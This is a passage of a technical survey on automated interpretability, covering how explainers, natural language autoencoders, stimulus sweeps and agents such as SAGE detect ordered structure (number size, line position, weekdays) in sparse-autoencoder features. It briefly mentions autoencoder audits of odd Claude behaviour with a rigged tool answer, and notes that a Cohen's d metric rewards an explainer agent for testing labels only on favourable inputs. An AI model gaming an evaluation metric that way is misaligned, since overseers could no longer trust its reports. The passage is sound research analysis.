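A feature also affects which tokens the model predicts next, and the tokens it promotes can reveal something that is not apparent from the inputs. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) tested two ways of finding these tokens.

Their vocabulary projection method treats the feature's decoder direction as if it were the model's final state and calculates the score it would give every token in the vocabulary. The explainer receives the 50 highest-scoring and 50 lowest-scoring tokens. Their token-change method holds the feature at a high activation while the model reads 32 short random texts, then lists the tokens whose scores change most on average. Neither method requires searching a large corpus.

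The researchers tested each label by amplifying its feature while the model wrote text, then having a judging model use the label to pick out that text from three sets. For SAE features of Gemma 2 2B's internal states, labels made from top-activating examples passed 49% of the time and labels made from vocabulary projection passed 56.5%, compared with 33% for random guessing. Labels from top-activating examples better predicted which inputs activate a feature. Labels that combined the evidence usually did best on both tests.

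The researchers also compared the input and output labels of 100 features by hand. In 41 cases the two were similar, and in 23 they described different aspects that made sense together. One of these 23 features had the input label "References to political events and milestones", but it promotes words for days, weeks, weekends and months. These words belong to an ordered domain that was not apparent from the inputs. The output label was about "time measurement", so it still named only a category.

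Output tokens look most promising for detecting succession. If a feature is active on "Monday" and promotes "Tuesday", an explainer needs both facts to arrive at "the next day", because the inputs alone suggest the label "Monday" and the outputs alone suggest "say Tuesday". A real example may be Goodfire's GPT-2 feature that promotes numbers ending in 2 and, for some inputs, is active mainly on years ending in 1. None of the four features that Gur-Arieh and colleagues use to illustrate their comparison shows succession, so it is unclear whether their combined labels would capture it.

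One feature can represent only a small part of such a relation, because its decoder direction is fixed and its direct effect always promotes the same tokens. A feature that directly promotes Tuesday after Monday can't also promote Wednesday after Tuesday. The general rule "name the next day" would require several features, or later layers that turn the same vector into different predictions in different contexts.

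The second possibility would show up only if the explainer saw the promoted tokens separately for each prompt. Token change averages over prompts, which would blur the effect. Paulo and colleagues list the tokens prompt by prompt when they explain features by their effects on the output. In their worked example, intervening on a neuron promotes "4", "10" and "40" after an inequality, and "one" after "For some reason". The sample answer, "numbers", is reasonable for this neuron, but an explainer could easily copy it for a neuron that promotes the next number.

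Output tokens are likely to help less with features that track position. Gur-Arieh and colleagues warn that their methods may work poorly on such features because position is hard to express in single tokens. Vocabulary projection also works worst in early layers, and the Llama line-position features that Sinii and Balagansky studied are in layer 5 of 32.

The tokens a feature promotes can also suggest which inputs might activate it. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took Gemma features with no recorded activations and built prompts from their promoted and suppressed tokens, or from labels based on those tokens. They found at least one activating prompt for 62% of the features of the model's internal states, but for only 9% of those of its feed-forward layers. The same method might have uncovered the even and odd years missing from the top examples of Goodfire's "pros and cons" feature.

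### Explainers that read a feature's vector

Several recent explainers work without example texts. In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) insert a feature's decoder direction into the internal states of a Gemma 3 model while it reads a fixed prompt, and train the later layers to write the feature's label. Their best version has 27 billion parameters and was trained on 48,000 labelled features. On features it had not seen, it agreed with the published label in 52%, 56% or 81% of cases, depending on how they selected the test features. Without this training, the same model agreed in less than 3% of cases.

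Neuronpedia made the published labels from top-activating examples, so SAEVerbalizer learns from labels that tend to leave out order. The agreement test would also count some better answers as mistakes. If SAEVerbalizer described a feature as peaking near character 62 and the published label was "names referenced in the text", the judging model would record a disagreement. Meng and colleagues also kept only features whose examples share a coherent pattern, which is sensible but probably removes many line-position features. Their case studies cover words, prefixes and combinations of concepts such as "love of coffee". Neither the case studies nor the agreement test checks an ordered quantity.

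Better training labels would not remove a more basic limit. The decoder direction determines what a feature adds to the state, but the encoder determines when it is active. Suppose that the states for successive values lie around a circle, and that a feature's activation depends on the angle θ between the state and the feature's peak:

$$a(\theta) = \max(0,\ \cos\theta - t)$$

A feature with a threshold t of 0.5 is active up to 60 degrees on either side of its peak, while one with a threshold of 0.9 is active up to only 26 degrees. Both could have the same decoder direction, and an explainer that reads only that direction could not tell them apart. It might learn to name the peak but could not determine the width.

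*SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) adds feedback from real activations. It first trains a model on Neuronpedia's labels, then has it propose several labels for each new feature. Another model writes texts to fit each label, and the label's score is the feature's highest activation on any of those texts. Further training favours high-scoring labels over plausible ones that scored lower. On one layer of Gemma 2 9B, texts written from the resulting labels activated the right feature 46% of the time, compared with 21% for Neuronpedia's default labels and 40% for labels by Claude Sonnet 4.5.

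This is clearly better at finding what activates a feature most. One label led to a text with an activation of 135.5, while the strongest recorded example had 80.6. But a score based on the maximum gives no credit for describing the rest of the tuning curve. For the invented rising feature, "the number 100" earns the highest score, so "numbers, with activation growing with their size" could not score higher.

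### Natural language autoencoders

Anthropic's natural language autoencoders read the model's whole internal state at a token, which combines many features. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, 2026) train two language models together. One describes the state in a few short paragraphs, and the other rebuilds the state from that description alone. The description gets a higher reward when the rebuilt state has a smaller error. For three Claude models, the rebuilt states captured 60% to 80% of the variance.

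This training could encourage exact statements about order, because a description that included "character 62 of the line" would help the second model rebuild the part of the state that represents position. But the incentive is probably weak, since line position likely accounts for only a small share of the variance in a typical state, and the method already loses 20% to 40% of the total.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues evaluated the descriptions on tasks with known answers, such as inferring a user's gender or occupation, and used them to investigate odd behaviour in Claude models. Some of these investigations involved numbers. In one, a rigged tool returned 492 for a problem whose answer was 491, and the descriptions suggested that the model had already worked out 491 itself. None of the investigations varied a quantity step by step to test whether the descriptions changed with it. The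 researchers also state that the method can't currently provide insight into the geometry of representations, which would include the curve of line positions and the weekday ring.

Descriptions were more often right about general themes than about details, and they sometimes contained invented quotations. These errors also make order harder to detect, because it requires details such as "62 characters in", not just themes such as "text with a fixed line width". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trust a claim more when it recurs across neighbouring tokens, but this rule works poorly for a quantity that changes with every token. A better check would be whether the reported position increases by the right amount from one token to the next.

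Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, come closest to testing an ordered quantity. They trained autoencoders on Qwen3-8B and tested whether the descriptions reveal the age of a blog's author or the period of a book written between 1700 and 1920. For almost every wording of the question, Qwen answered more accurately from the descriptions than from the original text, so the descriptions contain some information about age and date. But the researchers divided both quantities into three groups and scored the answers as categories, so confusing the earliest books with the latest counts the same as confusing neighbouring periods. Asking for a year instead could show, with the same texts, whether the estimates follow the true dates within each group.

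Their results also suggest that longer training won't necessarily help. Accuracy on historical period rose early in training and then declined, even though the rebuilt states kept getting closer to the originals. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the descriptions may have dropped information that contributes little to the reconstruction. Descriptions could lose line position for the same reason.

To use an autoencoder on a feature, one could give it either the states at tokens where the feature is active or the feature's vector itself. The second option is less natural because the autoencoder was trained on complete states. However, *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) found that the method can describe some vectors that are not ordinary states. For analogies made by combining word vectors, the descriptions mostly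 named the target word. The method is therefore worth trying on the difference between the average states for characters 40 and 80, where a useful description would mention a later position in the line. The paper tested analogies and differences between models, but not quantities.

A good reconstruction would not prove that the description states the order. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that a text can be enough to identify a state without explaining what the state represents. For example, if the description quotes the current line, the second model could count the quoted characters and reconstruct the line position correctly, even though the description never mentions position. Rewording the quotation to change its length would expose this, because the reconstructed position would change with it.

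## Running a sweep over ordered stimuli and reading the result

A sweep uses texts written for the test, which step one variable through its ordered values while the other words stay the same. Even a wide sample of web text, by contrast, contains only the values that people happened to write, in the contexts where they wrote them. Each run of the model gives the activation of every feature, so one sweep produces tuning curves for the whole dictionary.

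### Building the sweep

For the size of a whole number, a sweep could go as follows:

1. Choose the values, for example every number from 0 to 99.
2. Write many templates with a slot for the number, such as "The answer is n" and "Turn to page n".
3. Put every number into every template, so that all the numbers appear in exactly the same sentences.
4. Run the sentences through the model and record each feature's activation at the number and at the tokens after it.
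5. For each feature, average the activations for each number over the templates, then rank the features by how much these averages vary.

With 50 templates, this comes to 5,000 sentences, or perhaps 50,000 tokens, which is half a percent of the 10 million tokens that Delphi processed in Paulo and colleagues' setup. A sweep with a single template, such as Wu and colleagues' "The number is n", uses even fewer tokens, but it can't separate the effect of the number from the effect of the sentence.

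The later tokens matter because a model may process a number there. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch et al., 2024) traces how four language models complete prompts such as "226 − 68 =". In Llama 3 8B, a few attention heads copy each number to the "=" sign, and later layers compute the answer there. A sweep that recorded activations only at the numbers would miss that computation.

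Ranking features by the plain variance of their averages favours features with large activations, as in Sinii and Balagansky's line-position study. Dividing by the total variance of the feature's activations removes this bias:

$$\eta_j^2 = \frac{\mathrm{Var}_v\,[\tau_j(v)]}{\mathrm{Var}\,[f_j]}$$

The result is a number between 0 and 1, the share of the feature's variation that depends on the value. Doubling all of a feature's activations does not change this share. Pure noise scores above zero because averages over a limited number of templates are almost never exactly equal. With K values and T templates, the expected share for noise is (K − 1)/(KT − 1). Writing more templates helps, because for seven weekdays this share falls from about 18% with five templates to less than 2% with 50.

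A high η² means that the activation depends on the value, but it need not follow any order. A feature active only on 17, 42 and 88 would also score highly. We therefore use the ranking only to pick candidates and test for order with a separate statistic. Reordering the values would not change η², so choosing features this way doesn't bias the later test.

### What else changes along the ordering

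Consecutive values differ in more than their position, and some of these differences can imitate an order.

Tokenization can distort a sweep over numbers. Llama 3 8B has a single token for each number up to about 1,000, while Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J start splitting numbers at around 520, according to Nikankin and colleagues. In Pythia, a feature that responds to the second piece of a split number could look like one that detects numbers above 520. An experimenter can control for this by using only values with the same number of tokens, then repeating the sweep with the numbers written as words.

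Shared digits can make a sweep misleading even when every number is one token. One neuron in the first layer of Llama 3 8B activates for numbers near 17 and near 170. In a sweep from 0 to 99, it would show a clear peak at 17 and probably get the label "numbers around 17". A sweep that extends past 170 reveals the second peak, which suggests that the neuron responds partly to how the number is written.

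Word frequency can make a feature look ordinal when it isn't. People write small numbers more often than large ones, so the activation of a feature that responds to rare tokens will tend to rise with the number. Round numbers help separate rarity from size. Because 50 and 100 are more common than their neighbours, activation should dip there if the feature tracks rarity, but not if it tracks size. For orderings without such exceptions, one can regress activation on the logarithm of each word's frequency and test whether the residuals still follow the order.

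Texts about Friday, Saturday and Sunday often concern leisure, so a leisure feature could be active on all three. Because the days are consecutive, this could be mistaken for a response to calendar order. Varied templates help, especially ones in which the usual association is irrelevant, such as "The file is called Friday", but they can't remove an association that the model attaches to the word itself. To distinguish that association from calendar order, one has to look for order among the three leisure days or among the other four. A leisure feature gives no reason for Wednesday to come between Tuesday and Thursday.

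Running the same analysis on similar words with no natural order checks the whole procedure. For weekdays, these could be seven fruits with about the same frequencies and numbers of tokens, in arbitrary order. If the analysis finds as many "ordered" features for fruits as for weekdays, it is picking up chance patterns or a fault in the method. Ordering the fruits by frequency instead shows how much of a trend frequency alone can produce.

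### Statistics for a trend, a bump and a period

#### Trends

For a monotone feature, the usual statistic is Spearman's rank correlation. It replaces both the values and the mean activations with their ranks and measures how well the two rankings agree. For n values without ties,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_v d_v^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where d_v is the difference between the rank of value v and the rank of its mean activation. A curve that always rises scores 1, one that always falls scores −1, and a bump in the middle of the range scores about 0. Since many SAE activations are exactly zero, ties are common, and tied values should share their average rank.

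Features with very different curves can all get a high score. The invented feature that rises evenly with a number scores 1, and so does its fourth power, because both put the numbers in the same order. The bump centred on 100 also scores 1 in a sweep from 1 to 100, because it starts to fall only after 100. Extending the sweep to 200 would show the fall. A feature that is off for the lower half of the range and on for the upper half scores 0.87. An explainer should therefore be given the curve as well as the correlation before it writes "grows steadily".

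#### Bumps

Describing a bump requires its peak (the value with the highest mean activation) and its width (the range over which the curve stays above half its maximum). For the invented feature that peaks at character 62 of a line, the curve stays above half its maximum from about character 50 to character 74.

The highest of a hundred noisy averages always looks like a peak, so the data that locate it can't also confirm it. One solution is to find the peak using half of the templates and test it on the other half. In that second half, the rank correlation between activation and value should be positive below the peak and negative above it.

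#### Periods

To test for a period P, one fits a wave to the mean activations:

$$\tau(v) \approx m + A\cos\frac{2\pi v}{P} + B\sin\frac{2\pi v}{P}$$

If the n values are evenly spaced and cover a whole number of periods, the share of the variance that the wave accounts for is

$$R_P^2 = \frac{n\,(A^2 + B^2)}{2\sum_v (\tau(v)-m)^2}$$

Repeating this for every period that fits the sweep gives the Fourier spectrum. The sweep needs to cover several periods, because a wave that completes only half a cycle is hard to distinguish from a trend.

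The invented feature that repeats every ten numbers has 86% of its variance at period 10 and nearly all the rest at period 5. The period-5 variance arises because the ReLU flattens the lower half of the wave, which adds faster components. It is easy to misread as a separate cycle.

The spectrum is even more misleading for a sharper feature. If a feature is equally active on every number ending in 7 and inactive otherwise, only 22% of its variance is at period 10, and the rest is spread over periods of 5, 3⅓, 2½ and 2. A better test here is to group the numbers by their last digit and measure the share of the variance that lies between groups. That share is 100% for both features.

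Grouping also has a weakness, since more groups fit noise better. With 100 numbers, ten groups explain about 9% of the variance in pure noise, and 50 groups explain about 49%. A claimed period must explain more variance than pure noise would with the same number of groups.

Trends and periods can also occur together. Kantamneni and Tegmark found in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* that three mid-sized models represent numbers as a generalized helix, which combines a steady rise with rotation. A feature that measures one direction through such a helix could slope and oscillate at once. Adding a straight-line term to the wave fit accounts for a strong trend that could otherwise hide a weak period.

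### The seven days of the week

Weekdays are the most popular example of cyclic structure, but seven values provide surprisingly little evidence about a single feature.

A curve over seven days splits into three waves, with one, two and three cycles per week. We expect a feature that changes gradually around the week to produce the slowest wave, called the first harmonic. A cosine with one cycle per week has all of its variance in the first harmonic. A feature that is active only on Monday has exactly a third of its variance there, because a single spike contains equal amounts of all three waves.

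Even random values have, on average, a third of their variance in the first harmonic. If the seven means were independent normal noise, the chance of this share exceeding r would be (1 − r)². About 1% of such features would exceed 0.9, or 160 features in a dictionary of 16,000. A high share is therefore weak evidence when it comes from a search through a large dictionary.

A permutation test asks how often other orders of the days would fit at least as well as the calendar. Rotating or reversing a circle doesn't change which days are neighbours, so the number of distinct cyclic orders is

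$$\frac{(7-1)!}{2} = 360$$

Seven weekdays have 6!/2 = 360 cyclic orders, counting rotations and reflections as the same, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/360, or about 0.003. Among 16,000 features whose seven activations all differ but have nothing to do with the calendar, about 44 would reach that value by chance, so a weekday sweep can't single out one feature from a whole dictionary. A month sweep can, because twelve months have 11!/2 = 19,958,400 cyclic orders, and the expected number of features that reach the smallest p-value by chance is below 0.001.

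Many weekday features can't reach 1/360 because tied activations make several orders fit equally well. The table shows this for six invented features.

| Activation over the week | Share in first harmonic | Orders that fit at least as well | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday only | 0.33 | 360 | 1.00 |
| Saturday and Sunday equally | 0.65 | 120 | 0.33 |
| Monday 1, Tuesday 0.6, Wednesday 0.2 | 0.67 | 48 | 0.13 |
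| Cosine peaking on Monday, cut off at zero | 0.85 | 24 | 0.07 |
| Full cosine peaking on Monday | 1.00 | 4 | 0.01 |
| Full cosine peaking slightly after Monday | 1.00 | 1 | 0.003 |

The weekend feature is a category with no order, yet nearly two thirds of its variance is in the first harmonic. The permutation test shows that this is not evidence of cyclic structure, because a third of all orders put Saturday next to Sunday and so give the same share.

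The cut-off cosine is the most worrying case, because a ReLU would turn a real wave into this shape. It is active only on Sunday, Monday and Tuesday. One in fifteen orders of the days (6.7%) puts Sunday and Tuesday on either side of Monday, so the feature could never pass the usual 5% threshold. Adding templates to the sweep wouldn't change this, because it makes the seven averages more precise but doesn't increase their number.

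Testing fewer features helps. If the ranking by η² first reduces the dictionary to 18 candidates, a p-value of 1/360 is just small enough to pass a standard correction for multiple tests, since 18/360 is 5%. With more than 18 candidates, evidence for a weekly cycle has to come from several features together.

#### Do the ends meet?

A good fit to a cosine still leaves open whether the order closes into a circle. A feature that peaks on Monday gives a direct test. In a cycle, Sunday and Tuesday are equally close to Monday, so the feature should respond to both about equally. In a list that runs from Monday to Sunday, Sunday is as far from Monday as possible. One can compare the two days after subtracting the average for Thursday and Friday, which are furthest from Monday on the circle:

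$$W = \frac{\tau(\text{Sun}) - \tau_{\text{far}}}{\tau(\text{Tue}) - \tau_{\text{far}}}$$

W is 1 for both cosines in the table that peak exactly on Monday, and 0 for the feature that falls from Monday to Wednesday. It is undefined for the Monday-only feature, which carries no information about the neighbouring days. W is mostly noise when its denominator is close to zero, so it is only worth computing for features that clearly respond to Tuesday.

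A value near 1 is not conclusive, because American calendars usually start the week on Sunday, and a plain list from Sunday to Saturday also puts Sunday next to Monday. To rule out such a list, one can take a feature that peaks on Sunday and compare its responses to Saturday and Monday. A list has to break somewhere, usually between Sunday and Monday or between Saturday and Sunday, and the two tests together cover both places. In the second test, the response to Monday is more informative, because a strong response to Saturday might only mean that the feature responds to weekends.

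### Grids of addition prompts

When a feature depends on two variables, one can sweep both and plot the activation as a grid. The clearest examples come from work on arithmetic.

Nikankin and colleagues plotted individual neurons' activations at the "=" sign for pairs of numbers from 0 to 300, for each of the four basic operations. Many of the plots had patterns that a person could recognise. One neuron in Llama 3 8B was strongly active for subtractions with results between 150 and 180, such as 226 − 68. They also passed single numbers through the first layer and found one neuron active for numbers above 100 and another for numbers that end in 8. A sweep over one variable is enough to show both patterns, the first a step and the second a cycle with a period of ten.

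The researchers then automated the classification. They listed simple rules, such as "the first number is even" or "the result is between 150 and 180". If k prompts fit a rule, they took the k prompts that activated the neuron most strongly and counted how many of them fit it. For rules about promoting the answer, they ranked prompts by the activation multiplied by the neuron's effect on the correct answer. They counted a neuron as implementing a rule if the overlap was at least 60%. This classified 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation.

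The 60% threshold is stricter for some rules than for others. Half of all prompts have an even first number, so a neuron unrelated to parity would overlap with that rule by about 50%. A rule such as "leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 11" covers only 9% of prompts, so an overlap of 60% is strong evidence for it. The method also ignores how the activation varies among the strongest prompts, so a smooth bump centred on 165 and a flat block from 150 to 180 could get the same label. People chose the list of rules, as the researchers acknowledge, so the method can only find patterns that someone has already thought of.

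There is good evidence that the patterns matter to the models. Removing all the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy on prompts that fit the rule by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%. Accuracy generally fell less on prompts that did not fit the rule.

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic applied the same kind of plot to features from a cross-layer transcoder trained on Claude 3.5 Haiku. They used all 10,000 prompts of the form "calc: a+b=" with a and b from 0 to 99. In the resulting grids, a diagonal band means the feature depends on the approximate sum, a stripe means it depends on one of the two numbers, and regularly spaced dots mean it depends on last digits. For 36 + 59, some active features track the approximate size of the numbers and of the sum, and others track the last digits. One of the last-digit features responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9.

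That feature shows how much a sweep can add to ordinary examples. In web text, it is active in a table of astronomical timings, a column of costs and academic citations. An explainer that saw only these would probably answer "numbers in tables and references". The grid makes the rule obvious, and the rule explains the examples. One citation is to volume 36 of a journal. The year before the journal was founded ends in 9, so adding 36 gives a publication year ending in 5.

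A sweep over one number could easily have missed this. With 59 as the second number, the feature's activation would repeat every ten steps, peaking whenever the first number ends in 6, but with 54 it would be flat. The other words in a template may therefore determine whether a real period appears, so a flat curve from one set of templates is only weak evidence against a period.

The form of a feature also limits which grids are possible. Suppose that a feature's activation before the ReLU is a sum of separate contributions from the two numbers, g(a) + h(b). Then

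$$[g(1)+h(4)] + [g(2)+h(3)] = [g(1)+h(3)] + [g(2)+h(4)]$$

If the feature is active on both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, the left side is positive, so the feature must also be active on 1 + 3 or 2 + 4 and can't respond only to sums of 5. An explainer that proposes "the sum is 5" for such a feature should first check 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. According to the Anthropic researchers, this limit is why the model needs intermediate features, like the one for numbers ending in 6 and 9, before it can represent a property of the sum.

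When they also suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95. Only the last digit changed, as one would expect if the two digits depend on separate features. However, people read these grids and wrote the labels by hand, so the work shows that sweeps reveal the order, but it doesn't show that an automatic explainer can describe it.

### Features for bracket depth

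Some ordered variables, such as bracket depth (the number of brackets still open), never appear in the text, but a short program can compute them. In *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, Menon, Krueger and colleagues (2024) trained small two-layer models on artificial languages and then trained SAEs on the models' internal states. For a language of nested brackets, they found a feature that activates above a certain depth. In one case, the threshold was 11 and the average depth was 8.3.

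Every example of this feature would be a bracket among other brackets, so the label "brackets" would fit them all. A plot of activation against nesting depth shows a step, so the label becomes "brackets more than 11 levels deep".

A second language consisted of arithmetic expressions with the operator written first, so the model had to track how many more expressions were needed to finish. One SAE feature was active exactly when this count was 1. Menon and colleagues held the feature at its maximum, at zero and at the negative of its maximum while the model continued several unfinished expressions. In the four examples they print, the model wrote the correct number of expressions (4, 1, 2 and 8) at every setting.

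The feature therefore has a very precise tuning curve but no visible effect on what the model writes. A label based on a sweep should describe the activation only as following the count. Evidence that the model uses the feature to count would have to come from an intervention like the one in the addition study.

The results also depended heavily on the SAE training method. SAEs that kept a fixed number of features active often had interpretable features, while those trained with the more common penalty on total activation consistently did not. A sweep could therefore find no ordered features because of the SAE rather than the model.

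### Can a language model read the curve?

After a sweep, an explainer receives a short series of numbers or a plot, so it no longer has to infer the order from scattered snippets. It has to recognise a trend, a peak or a period. Several benchmarks from 2025 and 2026 test this skill, but all of them use time series rather than feature activations.

The most relevant is Sen, Gottesman and colleagues (2025), in *BEDTime*, which tests whether models can match a series to a description of its shape. In one task, the model judges whether a description is true, and in the other it picks the right one out of four. For GPT-5.4-mini, the accuracies on two artificial datasets were:

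| Series length | Task | From numbers | From a plot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 values | True or false | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| 12 values | One of four | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| 2,048 values | True or false | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| 2,048 values | One of four | 0.76 | 0.98 |

Plots helped a lot with the long series and a little with the short ones. A table may be good enough for a sweep over months, which has 12 values, but a plot is safer for a line-position sweep, which has about 150.

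These tests are easier than labelling a feature, because the wrong descriptions were the most dissimilar ones available. Telling a rising line from a wave is much easier than telling a period of 7 from a period of 10. Free descriptions were considerably worse. Human annotators judged that GPT-4o identified the relevant patterns in 36% of its descriptions when it saw numbers and 89% when it saw plots. It located them correctly in 23% of cases with numbers and 75% with plots. GPT-4o is now an old model, but the drop from 36% to 23% suggests that locations, such as the peak of a bump, are harder to read from a list of numbers than the general shape.

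*MMTS-BENCH* (Yin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found a related weakness in the models it tested, which did worse on questions about part of a series than on questions about the whole. If the same holds for tuning curves, an overall trend would be easier for a model to report than the width of a narrow bump.

Stronger models still made errors in *TSRBench* (Yu, Guo and colleagues, 2026). Given series as text, DeepSeek-V3.2 answered 67.7% of the pattern questions correctly and GPT-5 answered 75.7%. These questions cover averages and other properties as well as trends and cycles, so the figures are not specific to order. Models often solved different problems with numbers than with plots, but giving them both improved results less than one would expect. It may work better to ask an explainer twice, once with the table and once with the plot, and to look more closely at any feature for which the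 answers differ.

#### Guessing from the axis

An explainer can also give the right answer without reading the data. While designing their benchmark, Yin and colleagues tried questions that a language model had written in a single step. Models answered about 57% of them correctly without seeing the series, compared with 37.5% expected from guessing. A more careful procedure with expert review reduced the models' accuracy without the series to 35%.

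Sweeps are especially prone to the same problem, because the axis labels reveal the expected answer. An explainer given the days of the week beside seven activations could write "follows the weekly cycle" whatever the activations are. One control is to shuffle the activations, leave the labels in order, and run the explainer again. If it still reports a cycle, its first answer isn't evidence that the feature has one. Replacing the day names with the numbers 1 to 7 is a milder check.

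Testing an explainer on artificial curves would show how often it makes such mistakes. In *TimeSeriesExamAgent*, Gwiazda, Cai and colleagues (2026) built an exam from more than 100 question templates, each linked to a program that generates a series for which a chosen answer is correct. The questions include the slope of a linear trend and how the amplitude of a sine wave changes. They report that models still struggled with abstract questions of this kind. The same design would suit tuning curves. Before using an explainer on real features, one could generate curves with trends, bumps or periods and realistic noise, add some curves with no order, and count how often the explainer names the right pattern.

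#### Letting code do the measuring

A simpler remedy is to compute the statistics first. Feng, Xie and colleagues (2026) did this in *Decoupling Perception from Description* to write training captions for a model that describes time series. A program calculated facts about each series and a language model only put them into words, which kept the language model's misreadings of the data out of the captions. On their test of series with several variables, the 4-billion-parameter model trained on these captions scored 0.283 for numerical facts, compared with 0.203 for GPT-5.4-nano. Both scores are low, which is another reason not to rely on a small model to read exact values from raw data.

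For a feature sweep, a program could calculate the rank correlation, the peak and width, the best period and the p-values, and pass them to the explainer along with the plot. A typical input might be "rank correlation 0.04, peak at 62, width 24, same peak in both halves of the templates". Even a modest model should be able to produce a correct label from that. The explainer could also compare the result with the corpus examples and find, for instance, that the feature is active only in text with line breaks.

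In this arrangement, the program detects the order and the language model describes it. This helps anyone who only wants accurate labels. But a good label is then poor evidence that the explainer can detect order by itself, so an evaluation of explainers should report results with and without the computed statistics.

### Somebody has to guess the variable

A sweep's main limitation is that, like any tuning curve, it tests only the variable someone chose. Numbers, dates and weekdays are easy choices because their values appear in the text. Bracket depth and the number of characters since the last line break are less obvious, so an analyst may not think to compute them.

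Even a good guess about which quantity a model represents can be slightly wrong. For example, the unsuccessful early probes of Gurnee and colleagues tested quantities that the model does not represent cleanly, such as a mixture of the current position and the line width.

Running a standard set of sweeps (numbers, years, months, positions and so on) on every feature would take little compute, but it would produce false positives, as attaching many variables to each example does. Twenty sweeps over 16,000 features give 320,000 tuning curves, and about 320 of them would pass a threshold of p < 0.001 by chance. A second run with new templates would remove the curves that passed because of noise, but not the features whose stable, arbitrary preferences happen to look ordered. Ruling those out also requires new values, such as numbers outside the original range.

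A standard set would still miss variables that nobody thought to include. Goodfire's *a geometric calculator* describes how Llama 3.1 8B works out which month comes six months after August. The model converts August to 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February. Suppose an SAE feature tracked this sum and peaked at 14. In a sweep over the starting month, always with "six months after", the feature would peak at August and look like an August feature. In a sweep over the answer, it would respond to February when the sum was 14 but not when it was 2, as in "one month after January", and averaging the two cases would blur the peak. The curve would make sense only when plotted against the sum, on a scale that continues past 12.

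## Explainer agents that choose their own experiments

An explainer agent could choose which variable to sweep, because it can write texts, run them through the model, look at the activations and revise its description. For example, if a feature's top examples had no common theme, the agent could guess that the feature tracks line position and test this on text with line breaks. Researchers have built several such agents since 2023. These agents can often narrow down which texts activate a feature, but their designers gave them few ways to test whether its activations follow an order.

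### Hypothesis, test, measurement, revision

SAGE, the system that Han and colleagues published in November 2025, follows this loop in an explicit form. GPT-5 plays every role in it. As the explainer, it reads ten top-activating examples from Neuronpedia and writes four hypotheses about the feature. As the designer, it writes a text for each hypothesis that should activate the feature if the hypothesis is right. The system runs the text through the model, and GPT-5 then compares the activation with the prediction and chooses one of four steps:

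- **Accept** the hypothesis if the activation is strong, as predicted.
- **Reject** it if repeated tests produce little activation or keep contradicting it.
- **Refine** it if the result fits only partly, and write a new test for the new wording.
- **Refute** the prediction if the result contradicts it, but keep the hypothesis for now and try a different text to learn why.

The loop continues until GPT-5 has accepted or rejected every hypothesis, or until the turns run out. GPT-5 then combines the accepted hypotheses into one explanation.

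An explainer that chooses its own experiments can test inputs that resemble the top-activating examples but don't activate the feature. For example, the standard method had labelled a feature of the small model Qwen3-4b as English negative contractions with "n't". SAGE tested "won't" and "don't", found that neither activated the feature, and narrowed the label to "can't".

GPT-5 could also write "activation grows with the size of the number" as one of its four hypotheses. Its instructions list linguistic patterns such as suffixes, semantic patterns such as topics, and structural patterns such as formatting, but they don't mention size, position or repetition.

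SAGE sometimes detects gradations. Its label for one feature, which responds to word pieces ending in "m", includes the ranking "UM ≥ OM > um > AM/IM". But this ranks the tokens by the activation itself. To produce an ordinal label, the agent would have to start from an ordering that exists independently of the activation, such as the size of numbers, and find that the activation follows it.

### Tests with two outcomes

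Even an agent that proposed an order would have trouble testing it, because most of its tests measure whether a text activates the feature, not how the activation changes along a series.

Given the invented feature whose activation is n/100, the explainer in the SAGE loop might propose "numbers", and the designer might test this with a sentence containing the number 12. The activation would be only 0.12, so GPT-5 would refine the hypothesis to "large numbers". Sentences with 95 and 90 would then give strong activations, and GPT-5 would accept the hypothesis. Each step is sensible, but the agent could have read the same label off the top examples. It never treats the three measurements as a series, so it misses that the activation rises steadily with the number.

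A longer series is unlikely under the instructions for SAGE's final review, which specify sentences of three to ten words and at most two or three further tests per hypothesis. A ten-word sentence usually ends before character 62, so it would rarely reach the peak of the invented line-position feature.

The agent in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) writes a larger batch of texts for each hypothesis, with 12 that should activate the feature and 12 similar ones that should not. It ranks the hypotheses by seven metrics, including detection, fuzzing, a language model's overall rating and two statistics computed from the activations. None of the metrics measures whether the activation follows an order within the activating texts.

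One of them even favours labels that leave the order out. Cohen's d divides the difference between the mean activations of the two groups by their pooled standard deviation:

$$d = \frac{\bar a_+ - \bar a_-}{s_{\text{pooled}}}$$

Suppose that the 12 negative texts contain no numbers and give zero activation. If the positive texts contain 12 numbers spread evenly from 1 to 100, the rising feature gets a d of about 2.2. If the numbers run only from 81 to 100, the activations hardly vary and d rises to about 21. This happens because d treats variation among the positive texts as noise, even when that variation reflects the order of the numbers. To get a high d, an agent should therefore propose "large numbers" and test it only on large numbers.

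This agent has a Python environment, so it could run a sweep and fit a curve. However, its instructions limit it to tasks the user explicitly requests and forbid it to change the code unless told to. Its report has a field for the semantic category, with "temporal" among the suggested entries, but no field for a direction, a peak or a period.

The agent built by Parkhamchuk and Payne comes closest to a sweep. It can inspect weaker activations and promoted tokens, and amplify the feature while the model generates text. It can also test a hypothesis by writing texts that should activate the feature, texts that should not, difficult cases meant to disprove it, or contrastive pairs in which only the hypothesised element changes.

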